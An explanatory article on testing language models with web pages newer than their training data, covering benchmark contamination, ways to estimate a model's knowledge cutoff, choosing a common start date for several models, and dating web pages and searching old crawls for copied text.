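# Testing language models on web pages newer than their training data

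## Why evaluators test on pages newer than the model

Evaluators test language models on pages newer than their training data to measure what the models can do when they cannot rely on memorized answers. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Evaluators usually measure a model with a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers, and count how many it gets right. But many benchmarks are on the public web, and developers train models on the public web, so a model may get a question right because the question and its answer were in its training data. One remedy is to write the questions from pages that appeared after the training data ends.

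### From web page to training data

A developer begins by collecting text. Much of it comes from crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save a copy of each. The Common Crawl Foundation publishes crawls for general use, and the text of three of them, from January to March 2025, fills about 28 terabytes. Some developers also run their own crawlers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 names the company's crawler, ClaudeBot, and lists the training material as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated.

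During training, the developer's software goes through this text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the model slightly better at predicting the next piece. The parameters can store enough to reproduce a fact, and sometimes a whole passage, even though the model doesn't keep copies of the pages. Recall means answering from this stored information, without a document or search result to read.

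A model's reported cutoff is the date its developer gives as the end of its training data. For Fable 5.1 it is June 2026, and the system card is dated September 1, so about two months of newer web pages existed when the card came out. Disclosure rules now call for such a date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, for example, has a field for the latest date of data collection. The reported cutoff may differ from the effective cutoff, which is the date up to which the model actually knows a given source or subject. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" six months earlier.

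### How test answers reach the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test questions, their answers, or text that gives the answers away. It can happen without anyone cheating. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text, most of it from the web, and searched it for questions from 24 benchmarks. They traced the matches they examined to four causes. Some benchmark writers had taken their questions from the web, as with the problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Other people had copied benchmark questions into new benchmarks or online quizzes, as happened with the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K. Papers and blogs had printed sample questions as illustrations. Occasionally, a benchmark question happened to match something already online.

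To estimate how common this is, Xu and colleagues cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared word for word in a given collection of text. They found that 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were dirty in DCLM-baseline, a filtered web collection that runs to 2022. The figure for SQuAD, a reading test, was 40.1%, but they checked its passages instead of its questions, so a match shows only that the passage was in the collection. Newer benchmarks also become contaminated over time. AIME 2024 had no dirty questions in the 2022 collection, but three of its 30 were dirty in a crawl from January 2025. These counts miss reworded copies because the index finds only exact matches.

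*LatestEval* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) distinguishes input-only contamination, where the training data contains the question text alone, from input-and-label contamination, where it contains the question and answer together. The second kind is generally worse, because the model can memorize the pair. It also seems to be more common. Among the contaminated questions that Xu and colleagues found in the 2022 collection, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. In the January 2025 crawl, 58% did, and another 30.2% appeared without an answer. The question alone can still raise a score, as Li and colleagues note from earlier work, because a model may learn something useful from the surrounding text. Inexact copies can also raise scores: *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, cites experiments in which masked or otherwise altered test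 examples helped almost as much as unaltered ones.

Ordinary world knowledge differs from contamination because it helps a model interpret a question without supplying the answer. Knowledge of what a ferry is, and that local councils sometimes own them, helps with a question about a council's ferry but doesn't identify which ferry the council bought. The distinction is less clear in a test of plain facts. Asking for the capital of France tests recall, and every page that mentions the French capital contains the answer. Contamination is a problem when the evaluator wants to measure something other than recall, such as reading, reasoning or searching.

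Outsiders cannot search for contaminated questions and drop them when developers keep their training data secret, as many do. Where developers have compared clean and contaminated questions, the results vary a lot. Li and colleagues report that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.8 on the contaminated part of HellaSwag, a commonsense test, and 63.5 on the clean part, while GPT-3 lost only one or two points on the clean parts of two other benchmarks. Some of any such gap may come from the clean questions being harder. An evaluator who cannot inspect the training data can still test the model on pages published after that data was collected.

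### The argument from dates

In an invented example, a developer gives June 30, 2026 as a model's cutoff. On August 20, a newspaper reports that the council of the island of Skarholm has bought a ferry called the *Maren Lisle*. An evaluator uses the article to write a post-cutoff question, meaning one based on material dated after the tested model's reported cutoff: "Which ferry did Skarholm's council buy in August 2026?" The reasoning is as follows, where T is the cutoff.

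1. The model's training data contains nothing from after T.
2. The answer did not exist before T.
3. So the training data does not contain the answer, and a correct answer cannot be recall.

The step from the premises to the conclusion is sound. The trouble lies in the premises, and either can fail.

The first fails if the developer's date is wrong or incomplete. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) found in *FreshLLMs* that ChatGPT could answer questions about Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although its stated cutoff was September 2021. Text from after the cutoff had evidently reached the model somehow.

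The second premise fails when a new page carries old information. For example, Skarholm's council may have named the *Maren Lisle* as its choice in its May minutes, and the August article may only report the signing. *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to benchmarks that collect newly released material without checking that its content is new. It points out that exam questions and programming problems get republished, so a recent date on the page doesn't show that they are new. The objection also counts against the claim in *LatestEval* that recent texts ensure no overlap with the training data.

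The second premise can also fail when the event is new but the answer is old. Vu and colleagues give the example of asking which show most recently won the Emmy award for outstanding drama series. When they wrote, the answer was *Succession*, which had also won in 2020, so a model from 2021 could name the 2020 winner and be right. The same would happen on Skarholm if the council had given its new ferry the old one's name. The premise therefore has to hold for the answer that the evaluator will mark as correct, not just for the event.

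### Three ways to give the test

The conclusion also rules out only one source for a correct answer and does not identify the actual source. How to interpret the answer depends on what else the model had to work with, which evaluators arrange in three ways.

Evaluators can test reading by giving the model the newspaper article together with the question. If the model replies "the *Maren Lisle*", it has found the name in the text and matched it to the purchase. The article's date matters because the model could answer a question about an old article from memory, and the evaluator would see the same correct reply. The test may still be too easy, since copying a ship's name out of a short article takes little understanding. To make it harder, Li and colleagues remove the sentence that contains the answer, so that the model has to infer it from the rest. Wu and colleagues put the relevant document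 among as many as seven unrelated ones.

In a closed-book test the model gets only the question, with no documents and no search. If both premises held, a model that answers the ferry question correctly had nothing to recall or read, so it either guessed or got the information from another source. A lucky guess is a serious possibility when there are four options, but much less so when the model must produce an unusual name. Another possible source is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before a user's conversation, which can include news. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, which described events after the model's training cutoff so that it would not deny them. An evaluator who asked about those events would get correct answers that came from neither training nor search. The closed-book test is therefore mainly a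 check on the questions. If a model does well on supposedly new questions, something is wrong with the questions, the dates or the set-up.

In the third arrangement, live retrieval, the model may search and read the current web while it answers. To answer the ferry question correctly, it must write a sensible query, pick a page that reports the purchase and read the name from that page. A correct answer shows that every step worked, but to find out which step failed after a wrong answer, the evaluator must also look at the pages the model retrieved. Unlike the other two arrangements, live retrieval risks search-time contamination, in which the search tool returns the test question or its published answer.

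A closed-book test measures p(*a* | *q*), the probability that the model produces the answer *a* given only the question *q*. If the test supplies the article *D*, it measures p(*a* | *q*, *D*). If the system has to find *D* by searching *C*, which is everything published up to the day of the test, the test measures p(*a* | *q*, *C*).

### The first benchmarks

Three early benchmarks established most of these methods, though the concern then was more with models going out of date than with contamination. The earliest, *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022), came largely from DeepMind. People and a language model wrote its questions from about 11 million dated English news articles published from 2007 to 2020. All the test questions carry a date in 2020, and about half concern news from the month before that date. The team then trained one model on articles up to the end of 2019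 and another on articles through 2020. Because the team controlled the training data, it did not have to take the first premise on trust, as anyone testing a commercial model must.

In the closed-book tests, the model trained on the 2020 news did better than the older one, as expected. Liška and colleagues also let the models search the stored articles. Adding the 2020 articles to the search index brought most of the improvement on recent questions, but retraining the model on them brought some further improvement. What a model learned in training can therefore affect its score even when it can search.

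In *RealTime QA*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) published about 30 multiple-choice questions every Saturday from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week, and immediately tested their own set of systems on them. They published 1,470 questions over the year from June 2022. When GPT-3 had to write out the answer itself, it matched the expected answer exactly 15.3% of the time in the closed-book test and 34.6% of the time with articles from a Google search.

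Kasai and colleagues estimate that about 12% of the questions did not need recent news, which could explain most of closed-book GPT-3's 15.3% score. For example, one question in the week Microsoft retired Internet Explorer was what year the browser first appeared. Even if GPT-3 answered every such question correctly, about three points would remain for lucky guesses and answers that had not changed. The same closed-book model scored 44.9% when given the quiz's answer options, which suggests that multiple choice is a poor way to test whether a model has had access to the news. Kasai and colleagues also reviewed the written answers from the system with search for the first six weeks. They found that 34% failed because the search had not returned the right article, and 13% because GPT-3 misread what it had.

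In *FreshLLMs*, Vu and colleagues introduced *FreshQA*, a benchmark of 600 fixed questions whose answers they update. They sorted the questions into those whose answers never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within a year, and those with a false premise that the model has to point out. Models without search did badly on the fastest-changing group, which includes "What is Brad Pitt's most recent movie as an actor?"

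One way to keep a test new is to reuse the same questions and update the answers. The questions have been public for years, though, so later models may well have trained on them and their old answers. This hurts a model if it repeats an answer that is no longer correct, but helps it if the answer hasn't changed or has become correct again. The evaluator also has to keep the answer key current. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) automates this by storing a small program with each question instead of an answer. On the day of the test, the program works out which date "yesterday" refers to, opens the relevant website and extracts the correct answer.

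The wording and answers of new questions should not be in a model's training data, but this lasts only until developers train on later text. The *RealTime QA* questions from June 2022 were new to GPT-3, but they predate a June 2026 training cutoff by four years. Someone therefore has to keep writing new questions, and Wu and colleagues observed that by late 2024 *RealTime QA* had hardly been updated in some time.

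## Finding the date at which a model's knowledge ends

The argument from dates needs a date T after which the training data contains nothing, and evaluators usually find several candidates for T. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a knowledge cutoff of April 30. In its training summary, however, OpenAI reports crawling the web until about May and says the latest data is from no later than August 6. An event from July 2026 therefore falls after the listed cutoff, but the training data may still cover it.

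### What developers publish

Developers mean different things by a cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) defines a "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date up to which a model's knowledge is fullest and most dependable. For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the model's training data. The earlier date is useful to someone deciding when to stop trusting the model's memory, but an evaluator needs the later one, because a single page from June 2025 can contain the answer to a test question.

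A cutoff date may also apply to only some subjects. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model's official description, gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. The company says this applies to the whole Gemini 3 family, although its *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives the same March date without the warning.

Some developers publish no usable cutoff date. Li, Wan and colleagues looked for the cutoffs of ten models in *FinCutBench* (2026) and found none for the four from Qwen, Alibaba's model family. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, they found only a date of May 2025 for some of the material and a crawl period of roughly 2024 to 2026. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) lists no public cutoff for the older DeepSeek-V3.2.

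Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, though developers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market (Mondaq, *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*). The summaries' stated purpose is to help people exercise rights such as copyright and data protection, so they don't always include the information an evaluator needs. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes many datasets with varying cutoffs, some as late as July 2026. Neither that summary nor OpenAI's gives separate dates for pretraining (the long first stage on general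 text) and the training that follows it.

### Estimating the date from dated documents

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, worked out a way to estimate a cutoff without seeing the training data. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), x₁ to xₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

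If a model gives each token a probability of one in twenty, its perplexity on the text is 20. Text that closely resembles the training data tends to have lower perplexity. Since people keep editing Wikipedia, a model trained on the March 2020 version of an article should predict that version slightly better than the versions from 2017 or 2023.

The team collected about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every article, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and averaged the rest. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. They also tested older models on New York Times articles, 500 for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. News articles rarely change after publication, so the team looked for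 the point at which the models began to predict new articles less well. This happened in early 2020, when the web crawls in those models' training data ended.

The results on Wikipedia varied. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, three models trained on an open text collection called the Pile, had their lowest perplexity on article versions from March 2020, the month of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model had its lowest perplexity on versions from 2019. FalconRW's training data excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model's perplexity still had a minimum around January 2020 because other websites had copied the articles.

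To find the reason, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training text for copies of the articles and matched each copy to the month whose version it most resembled. They found two causes. First, deduplication, which is meant to remove repeated text, missed copies that differed only in white space or citation numbers, and RedPajama's data even contained exact duplicates. Second, new crawls contain a lot of old text. A Common Crawl dump from 2023 includes versions of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016, and more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.

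The Pile's creators avoided this by including their Wikipedia copy three times on purpose. In a version of Pythia trained without those repeats, the sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

These dates show which version of a source a model fits best, which may not be the last version it learned from. RedPajama may fit the 2019 text of most articles best and still have learned facts from the 2023 copy. In that case, an evaluator who took 2019 as T and wrote questions about 2021 would be asking about material in the training data.

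The method is also less accurate on newer models. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) repeated it on five newer open models from the OLMo2 and Llama 3 families, all with training data up to December 2023. The minima fell between September 2018 and November 2020, at least three years too early. The average error across these models and eight older ones was 2.71 years.

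Van Adrichem and colleagues propose using verb tense instead. They give the model an opening such as "In 2021 there" and compare the probability of a past-tense verb with that of a present or future one. Their estimate is the first year for which the past tense is less probable. The estimates were off by an average of 0.85 years, or 0.75 years when the opening included the month, although the monthly version gave January 2029 for one model. That's a big improvement, but an evaluator choosing a start date for questions needs an estimate accurate to within weeks. Both methods also need the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, which commercial services often withhold.

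### Estimating the date from dated questions

A simpler approach, which works on any model, is to ask closed-book questions about each month and look for the month in which accuracy drops. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues did this with 200 four-option questions a month about financial facts from China and the United States, covering January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts flat at a high level, declines steadily, then stays flat at a low level, and they called the first month at the low level the boundary. To check whether later questions were simply harder, they also gave the questions to four older models. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50.2 percentage points between the first and last four months of its test period, compared with 3.9 points for the older models.

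Astra's boundary was June 2026, two months after its published knowledge cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, also had a boundary of June, four months after its published cutoff of February 16. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each had a boundary in the same month as their published cutoff.

These differences somewhat overstate how far the OpenAI models' knowledge extends, because the boundary is the first month in which accuracy has already bottomed out. A model whose knowledge stopped cleanly on April 30 would have a boundary in May. Astra's extra knowledge is therefore about one month, which fits OpenAI's statement that it crawled the web until about May. Sol's is about three months, but that estimate is uncertain. When Li, Wan and colleagues resampled the questions 1,000 times, most of Sol's boundaries ranged from March to June, and on the American questions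 alone the boundary was March. Haiku 4.5's exact match is also uncertain, since its resampled boundaries ranged from July 2024 to April 2025.

The boundary also varied by subject. For Haiku 5.5, it was March 2026 for questions about market movements, June for industries, and August for economics and policy. The August boundary is later than the June date Anthropic gives for the end of the training data, but it lies at the edge of the range the fitting procedure allowed, so it is weak evidence that the model was trained on later data. A boundary also doesn't guarantee that the model knows nothing about later months. Accuracy after the boundary can still be above chance, and the model may know individual facts from that period.

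Asking the model for its own cutoff is worse than any of these methods. *LLMLagBench* (2025), another test built on dated questions, puts the end of GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge at September 2023. OpenAI's declared date was July 2024, and the model's own answer was September 2021. Such answers probably come from fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on example conversations. When Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the OLMo2 models what year it was, the answers were scattered before fine-tuning and then settled on the most common year in the example conversations. A system prompt naming another year changed the answer in 94.6% of cases.

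### Knowledge that ends before the reported cutoff

If a model's knowledge ends earlier than its developer reports, questions about events after the reported date are still uncontaminated. The error matters when an evaluator compares those questions with older ones to see how much contamination has raised the score. For example, OpenAI's reported date for GPT-OSS-120B would put questions about early 2024 in the older group, but *LLMLagBench* estimates that the model knew little about that period.

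Suppose, for example, that contamination raises a model's accuracy by 20 percentage points on questions that were in its training data, and that the old and new questions are equally hard. If all the old questions were in the training data, accuracy is 20 points lower on the new ones. If half of the old questions come from months that the training data barely covers, the gap shrinks to about 10 points, and the evaluator underestimates the effect of contamination by half.

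Leaving out the doubtful months avoids most of this. When Li, Wan and colleagues compared models' performance on other financial tasks before and after the cutoff, they dropped the months between the start of the decline and the boundary.

### Knowledge added after pretraining

Data from after the reported cutoff is the more serious problem, because it can let a model answer supposedly new questions from memory. After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model and then usually apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Either stage can add newer text. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 counts prompts from reinforcement learning as training data. Anthropic and OpenAI also train on some users' conversations, depending on the users' settings and the companies' policies. A news article from July could enter the training data because a user pasted it into a conversation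 and asked for a summary.

A small amount of late data can shift a model's apparent date. OLMo2's developers pretrained it in two stages, using a smaller, carefully selected collection in the second. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that this second stage moved the year implied by the 7-billion-parameter model's verb tenses from 2022 to 2024, but this shift doesn't show how many new facts the model learned. Similarly, Astra's data from the summer of 2026 might include news, or it might consist of programming exercises that wouldn't help the model answer questions about current events.

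Evaluators have come to distrust published cutoff dates. *LatestEval*, for instance, left out Llama 2 because the model's training included data from July 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers don't intend their published knowledge cutoffs to separate training data from test data, and that the real cutoff can be a few months later than the stated one. It recommends using the release date as a strict upper bound, since most developers don't change a version's parameters after releasing it.

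An evaluator can use a model's release date even if the company discloses nothing about training, so the method works for Qwen as well as for Claude. However, a company can add news to the system prompt after release, or update a model without changing its name. To deal with such updates, the evaluator can request a fixed version where the company offers one and record the day of the test.

### One start date for several models

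To compare several models fairly, an evaluator should give them all the same questions, which must be new to every one of them. A common rule is to take the latest reported cutoff and add a safety margin. If the cutoffs are T₁ to Tₖ and the margin is *m*, the questions come from pages published after

S = max(T₁, …, Tₖ) + *m*

The 90-day margin allows for vague dates, since a cutoff of "June" could mean the 1st or the 30th, and for data that arrived late. *LiveBrowseComp*, a benchmark for models that search the web, also uses a 90-day window. The margin assumes that no developer added relevant data more than 90 days after its published cutoff. This assumption can fail for Astra, because 90 days after April 30 is July 29, eight days before the August 6 limit in OpenAI's training summary. Haiku 4.5's training data ends about five months after its reliable cutoff, so a 90-day margin counted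 from that cutoff would end about two months too early.

The published dates of three models from the summer of 2026 show how the choice works in practice.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Latest training data | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | August 6, 2026 | September 3, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 | July 23, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | no date in its model card | September 2, 2026 |

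Opus 5 has the latest knowledge cutoff, which the evaluator should read as May 31. Starting on June 1 would be a mistake, because Astra and Opus 5 both have training data from later in the summer. Adding 90 days to the cutoff moves the limit to August 29, which is later than every date in the table's third column. This is partly luck, because the 90 days cover Astra's late data only when counted from Opus 5's cutoff, which is later than Astra's. The limit may still be too early for Gemini, which Google released four days after August 29 without giving a date for its latest data.

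If the evaluator uses the release dates, the limit becomes September 3 and the test uses pages from September 4 onward. This excludes five more days of pages, but the evaluator no longer has to guess about Gemini. The evaluator would have to exclude the August 20 article about Skarholm's ferry, even though it is newer than every cutoff and data-collection date the three companies published.

Adding a newer model to the test can force the evaluator to discard more questions. Including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, released on October 17, would move the start date to October 18 and discard more than six weeks of questions for all four models. Including Qwen3.8-27B, released on August 14 without a published cutoff, would not move the start date. The evaluator could instead give each model its own start date, but then one model might score higher because its questions were easier.

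A comparison with older questions needs a second date, before which every model's training data covers the material well. Gemini's warning about some domains suggests January 2025. If the evaluator takes old questions from before that month and new ones from September 4, 2026 onward, about 20 months of pages go unused. The two groups may then differ in subject and difficulty as well as in whether the answers could have been in the models' training data.

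## Collecting web pages and proving when they were written

An evaluator who has chosen a start date, say September 4, 2026, needs pages whose text first appeared on or after that date. Recent pages are easy to find, but dating their text is harder because most of the dates that come with a web page record something other than when the text first appeared.

### The steps of a crawl

A crawler works through a list of sites and records when it saves each page. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *RefinedGAW*, with 26 crawls of German university websites from October 2012 to June 2025. They were building a text collection for research and training, but building a test takes much the same steps.

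Next, software extracts the article from the menus, advertisements and reader comments around it. Idahl and colleagues lost 58% of their 1.88 billion saved web pages at this step, because extraction failed or left 300 characters or fewer. Extraction also separates text written at different times, which matters for a test because a September article may sit beside a list of headlines from May.

The evaluator then gives each text a date, drops whatever is too old and removes duplicates. Idahl and colleagues computed a short code, or hash, from each text, so that identical texts got identical codes. This reduced 786 million texts to 111 million. A single changed comma produces a different hash, though, so lightly edited copies survive. To catch those, software can list the five-word sequences in two texts, A and B, and calculate the share they have in common:

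J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It's best to compare new pages with old ones before deleting the old ones. If the May version of an article is gone by the time its September reprint arrives, the reprint will look unique. When several copies exist, the text gets the date of the earliest one.

Finally, the evaluator stores a copy of each page with the time of the download. Without it, nobody can check what the page contained when the evaluator wrote the question. When Idahl and colleagues tried to download a sample of their web pages again in August 2026, only 36% were available, and only 5% yielded exactly the same text. Even for the June 2025 crawl, about a quarter of the pages were unavailable 14 months later. Sharing the stored copies may be difficult. Idahl and colleagues released addresses and descriptions but no page text, because it is unclear whether European law allows them to redistribute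 the text.

### Four dates for one article

Suppose Skarholm's council voted to buy the *Maren Lisle* on August 18. The newspaper published the story on August 20 and corrected a misspelled name on September 7, and a crawler saved the page on September 15. If the test's start date is September 4, dating the article by its last edit or by the crawl would let it into the test, although it was first published 15 days before the start date.

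The relevant date is when the text first appeared anywhere, because developers could have collected it from then on. The date of the events it describes is a poor substitute. An October ferry timetable may have been online since March, and a September article may retell a shipwreck from 1911.

The crawl date is the easiest date to get but the least informative about when a page was written. Common Crawl's index records, to the second, when its crawler fetched each page. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, finds a capture from June 13, 2021 of the 2008 specification of XML, a format for structured documents. The university crawls also picked up a lot of old text, as did the 2023 crawl that contained Wikipedia articles from 2016. Idahl and colleagues found 32% of their unique web texts in at least two crawls, which were about six months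 apart.

A crawl date shows only that the text existed by then. The same is true of a link to the page, a social media post about it or an archived copy. If a text first appeared on day *p*, and the evaluator finds traces of it from days e₁ to eₖ, then

*p* ≤ min(e₁, …, eₖ)

The evaluator needs to know that *p* ≥ S, where S is the start date. Traces can only prove that a page is too old, so the evaluator usually has to start from the publisher's own date and look for evidence against it.

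### Dates from the publisher

Most news articles carry a visible date, and many repeat it in structured data, which is code meant for search engines. This code has separate fields for the date of publication and the date of the last change. Google tells publishers that it doesn't rely on any single factor to date a page, because any of them can be wrong. It warns them not to give a page the date of an event it describes, and suggests removing other dates from the page if its systems keep choosing the wrong one. Google (2019) noted that some publishers don't provide a clear visible date.

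Some wrong dates are deliberate. Search engines may rank fresh pages higher, and Search Engine Land's *The truth about byline dates in SEO* describes sites that manipulate their dates to look fresh, as well as sites whose visible dates conflict with their structured data. Google can stop showing dates for sites that fake them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Date Bylines In Search Results Snippets Penalty* (2017), but the false date stays on the page. The date beside a Google result can be the date of publication or of an update, so restricting a search by date doesn't prove when a page was written.

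Even a correct date can be ambiguous. SalahEldeen and Nelson point out in *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013) that pages often leave out the time zone and that British and American sites order the day and month differently. "04/09/2026" means September 4 in Britain, which just qualifies for the test, and April 9 in the United States, which is nearly five months too early.

Some sites put the date in the page's address, as the Guardian does with "2025/mar/09". Changing an address breaks existing links, which gives publishers a reason to keep it, so the date usually survives later edits. But many sites have no dates in their addresses, and a reprint on another site gets a new address with a new date.

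Sites also publish lists of their pages, including sitemaps for search engines and RSS and Atom feeds that announce new items to subscribers' software. Some platforms offer an API, which lets programs request data such as upload times. SalahEldeen and Nelson used dates from these sources as the true dates for many of the 1,200 pages in their test. These sources can still be misleading, because the date in an ordinary sitemap is usually that of the last change, and a site can put an old article back into its feed.

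An evaluator can rely less on the publisher by saving a site's feed every day, beginning well before the start date. If an item first appears on September 12, the evaluator can confirm from the September 11 copy that it wasn't in the feed the day before. The item may still have appeared earlier on another site.

### Dates from servers and archives

A server may send a page with a Last-Modified header, a line stating when the page last changed. Thompson found this header in only about 17% of successful responses. It is also often useless, because many sites generate a page when someone requests it, and the header then gives the time of the request. Thompson examined 7.4 million pages that had the header and that Common Crawl had fetched on two days in September 2023. The Last-Modified time matched the crawl time to the second for 53% of them, and was within three seconds of it for 70%. Others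 were off by whole hours, probably because servers gave local time without a time zone. SalahEldeen and Nelson add that many servers deliberately report false recent dates so that search engines' crawlers will come back. The header is therefore a good reason to reject a page when its date is old, but it can't confirm that a page is new.

Wikis keep earlier versions of each page with the time of every edit. *DynaQuest* (2025) compares versions of Wikipedia pages and generates questions from the changes. The wiki's software sets the times, so editors can't easily fake them, and an evaluator can compare versions to see exactly which sentences were added. But the added material may be older than the edit, because an editor may have restored a deleted paragraph, copied text from another site or added a fact that is decades old.

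Web archives, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, record when they captured each page. SalahEldeen and Nelson give three reasons not to rely on the first capture alone to date a page: archives miss many pages, they often capture a page long after it appears, and some withhold their captures for 6 to 12 months. In their earlier work, the share of pages with an archived copy ranged from 16% to 79%, depending on where the pages came from. An evaluator who relies on a late first capture could mistake an old page for a new one.

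Combining signals helps, but often doesn't give the correct date. SalahEldeen and Nelson built a tool that checks archives, the Last-Modified header, links, tweets and search engine records. *Towards identifying Source credibility on Information Leakage in Digital Gadget Market* (2024), which applies the tool to blogs that leak product news, explains that the tool uses the earliest date it finds. In a test on 1,200 pages, the tool produced a date for 75.9% of the pages and the correct date for 32.8%.

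A cautious rule for a test is to keep a page only if all the publisher's dates fall on or after the start date and no outside trace of the page is from before that date. This rule discards some pages that are new enough, but that does less harm than including pages that are too old.

### Tempora-0325 and YourBench

Tempora-0325 is a public collection of 7,368 documents that appeared after March 1, 2025. They include government and company announcements, legal and medical reports, news, sports coverage and blogs. *Tempora*, the dataset's description, reports that the creators verified that each source was published after that date and checked time-sensitive information by hand. It doesn't specify which dating signals they used. Extraction reduced the average document from about 570 kilobytes to 6, and the cleaned version has 5,599 documents.

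The records contain an identifier, a source and the text, but no date. Anyone who needs documents from after April 15, for example, has to date them again. That is easy for a Guardian article with the date in its URL, but harder for many other pages.

The documents are also no longer new to recent models. Claude Haiku 4.5's training data runs to July 2025 and may include some of them, and the models from the summer of 2026 have later cutoffs. Tempora publishes its collection method so that others can build newer versions.

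*Yourbench* (Shashidhar, Fourrier and colleagues, 2025) introduced the collection along with a system of the same name, which uses language models to write test questions from any documents the user supplies, without human annotators. To check that such questions work as a test, the team used the system to imitate MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, with new questions. They tested 86 models for under $15 each, and the results correlated with those on the original benchmark at between 0.91 and 0.99.

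The new questions therefore separated strong models from weak ones much as the old ones did. This is limited evidence about contamination, because the correlation would still be perfect if every model lost ten points on the new questions. The models also ranged from 400 million to 405 billion parameters, and almost any sensible test would rank them in a similar order.

The correlation also does not show whether models rely on a supplied text or on prior knowledge. Tempora is better suited to that question because its documents can contradict what a model learned earlier. One is a Guardian article from March 2025 about a serious knee injury to Antoine Dupont, the captain of France's rugby team. If an evaluator supplies the article and asks whether Dupont can play in the next match, a model that relies on the text should answer no, while one that relies on older knowledge may answer yes.

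### Searching old crawls for the same text

A page can have a correct date and still contain old text. The evaluator can check by searching earlier crawls for each passage. Scanning terabytes of text each time would take too long, so Xu and colleagues built the search tool infini-gram mini around an FM-index, a compressed index that geneticists use to search DNA sequences.

To index the word "banana", for example, the program sorts the text starting at each position alphabetically, with the end of the word first. Beside each entry, it records the letter just before it in the word.

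| Row | Text from this position | Letter before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (end) | a |
| 1 | a | n |
| 2 | ana | n |
| 3 | anana | b |
| 4 | banana | (none) |
| 5 | na | a |
| 6 | nana | a |

To count how often "ana" occurs, the program works backwards from the last letter. Rows 1 to 3 begin with "a". Two of them have an "n" before them, and these lead to the two rows that begin with "na", rows 5 and 6. Both of those have an "a" before them, so "ana" occurs twice. The program gets from row *i* to the next row with the formula

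LF(*i*) = C[*c*] + rank(*c*, *i*)

Here *c* is the letter in the last column of row *i*. C[*c*] is the number of characters in the text that sort before *c*, including the end marker, and rank(*c*, *i*) is the number of times *c* appears in the last column above row *i*. For row 1 this gives 5 + 0, which is row 5.

The number of steps depends on the length of the phrase, not the size of the collection. The last column also compresses well, and the program can rebuild the text from it using a sample of the positions. The whole index takes up 44% as much space as the original text. Indexing all 46 terabytes took the equivalent of 50 days on one large machine. Counting the occurrences of a phrase of up to ten characters takes less than half a second, and a passage of 1,000 characters takes 8 to 25 seconds, depending on the collection.

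For their count of dirty questions, Xu and colleagues used the index to look up 50-character pieces, one starting at each word, and calculated

η = pieces that occur in the collection / all pieces

They call a text dirty at 80% or more, suspicious from 20% to 80%, and clean below 20%. They found notable overlap in 12 of their 24 benchmarks. Of the questions they sampled from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, 32.6% were dirty in the filtered web collection that runs to 2022, compared with 1.4% in the older Pile. Two commonsense tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, had no dirty questions in either collection.

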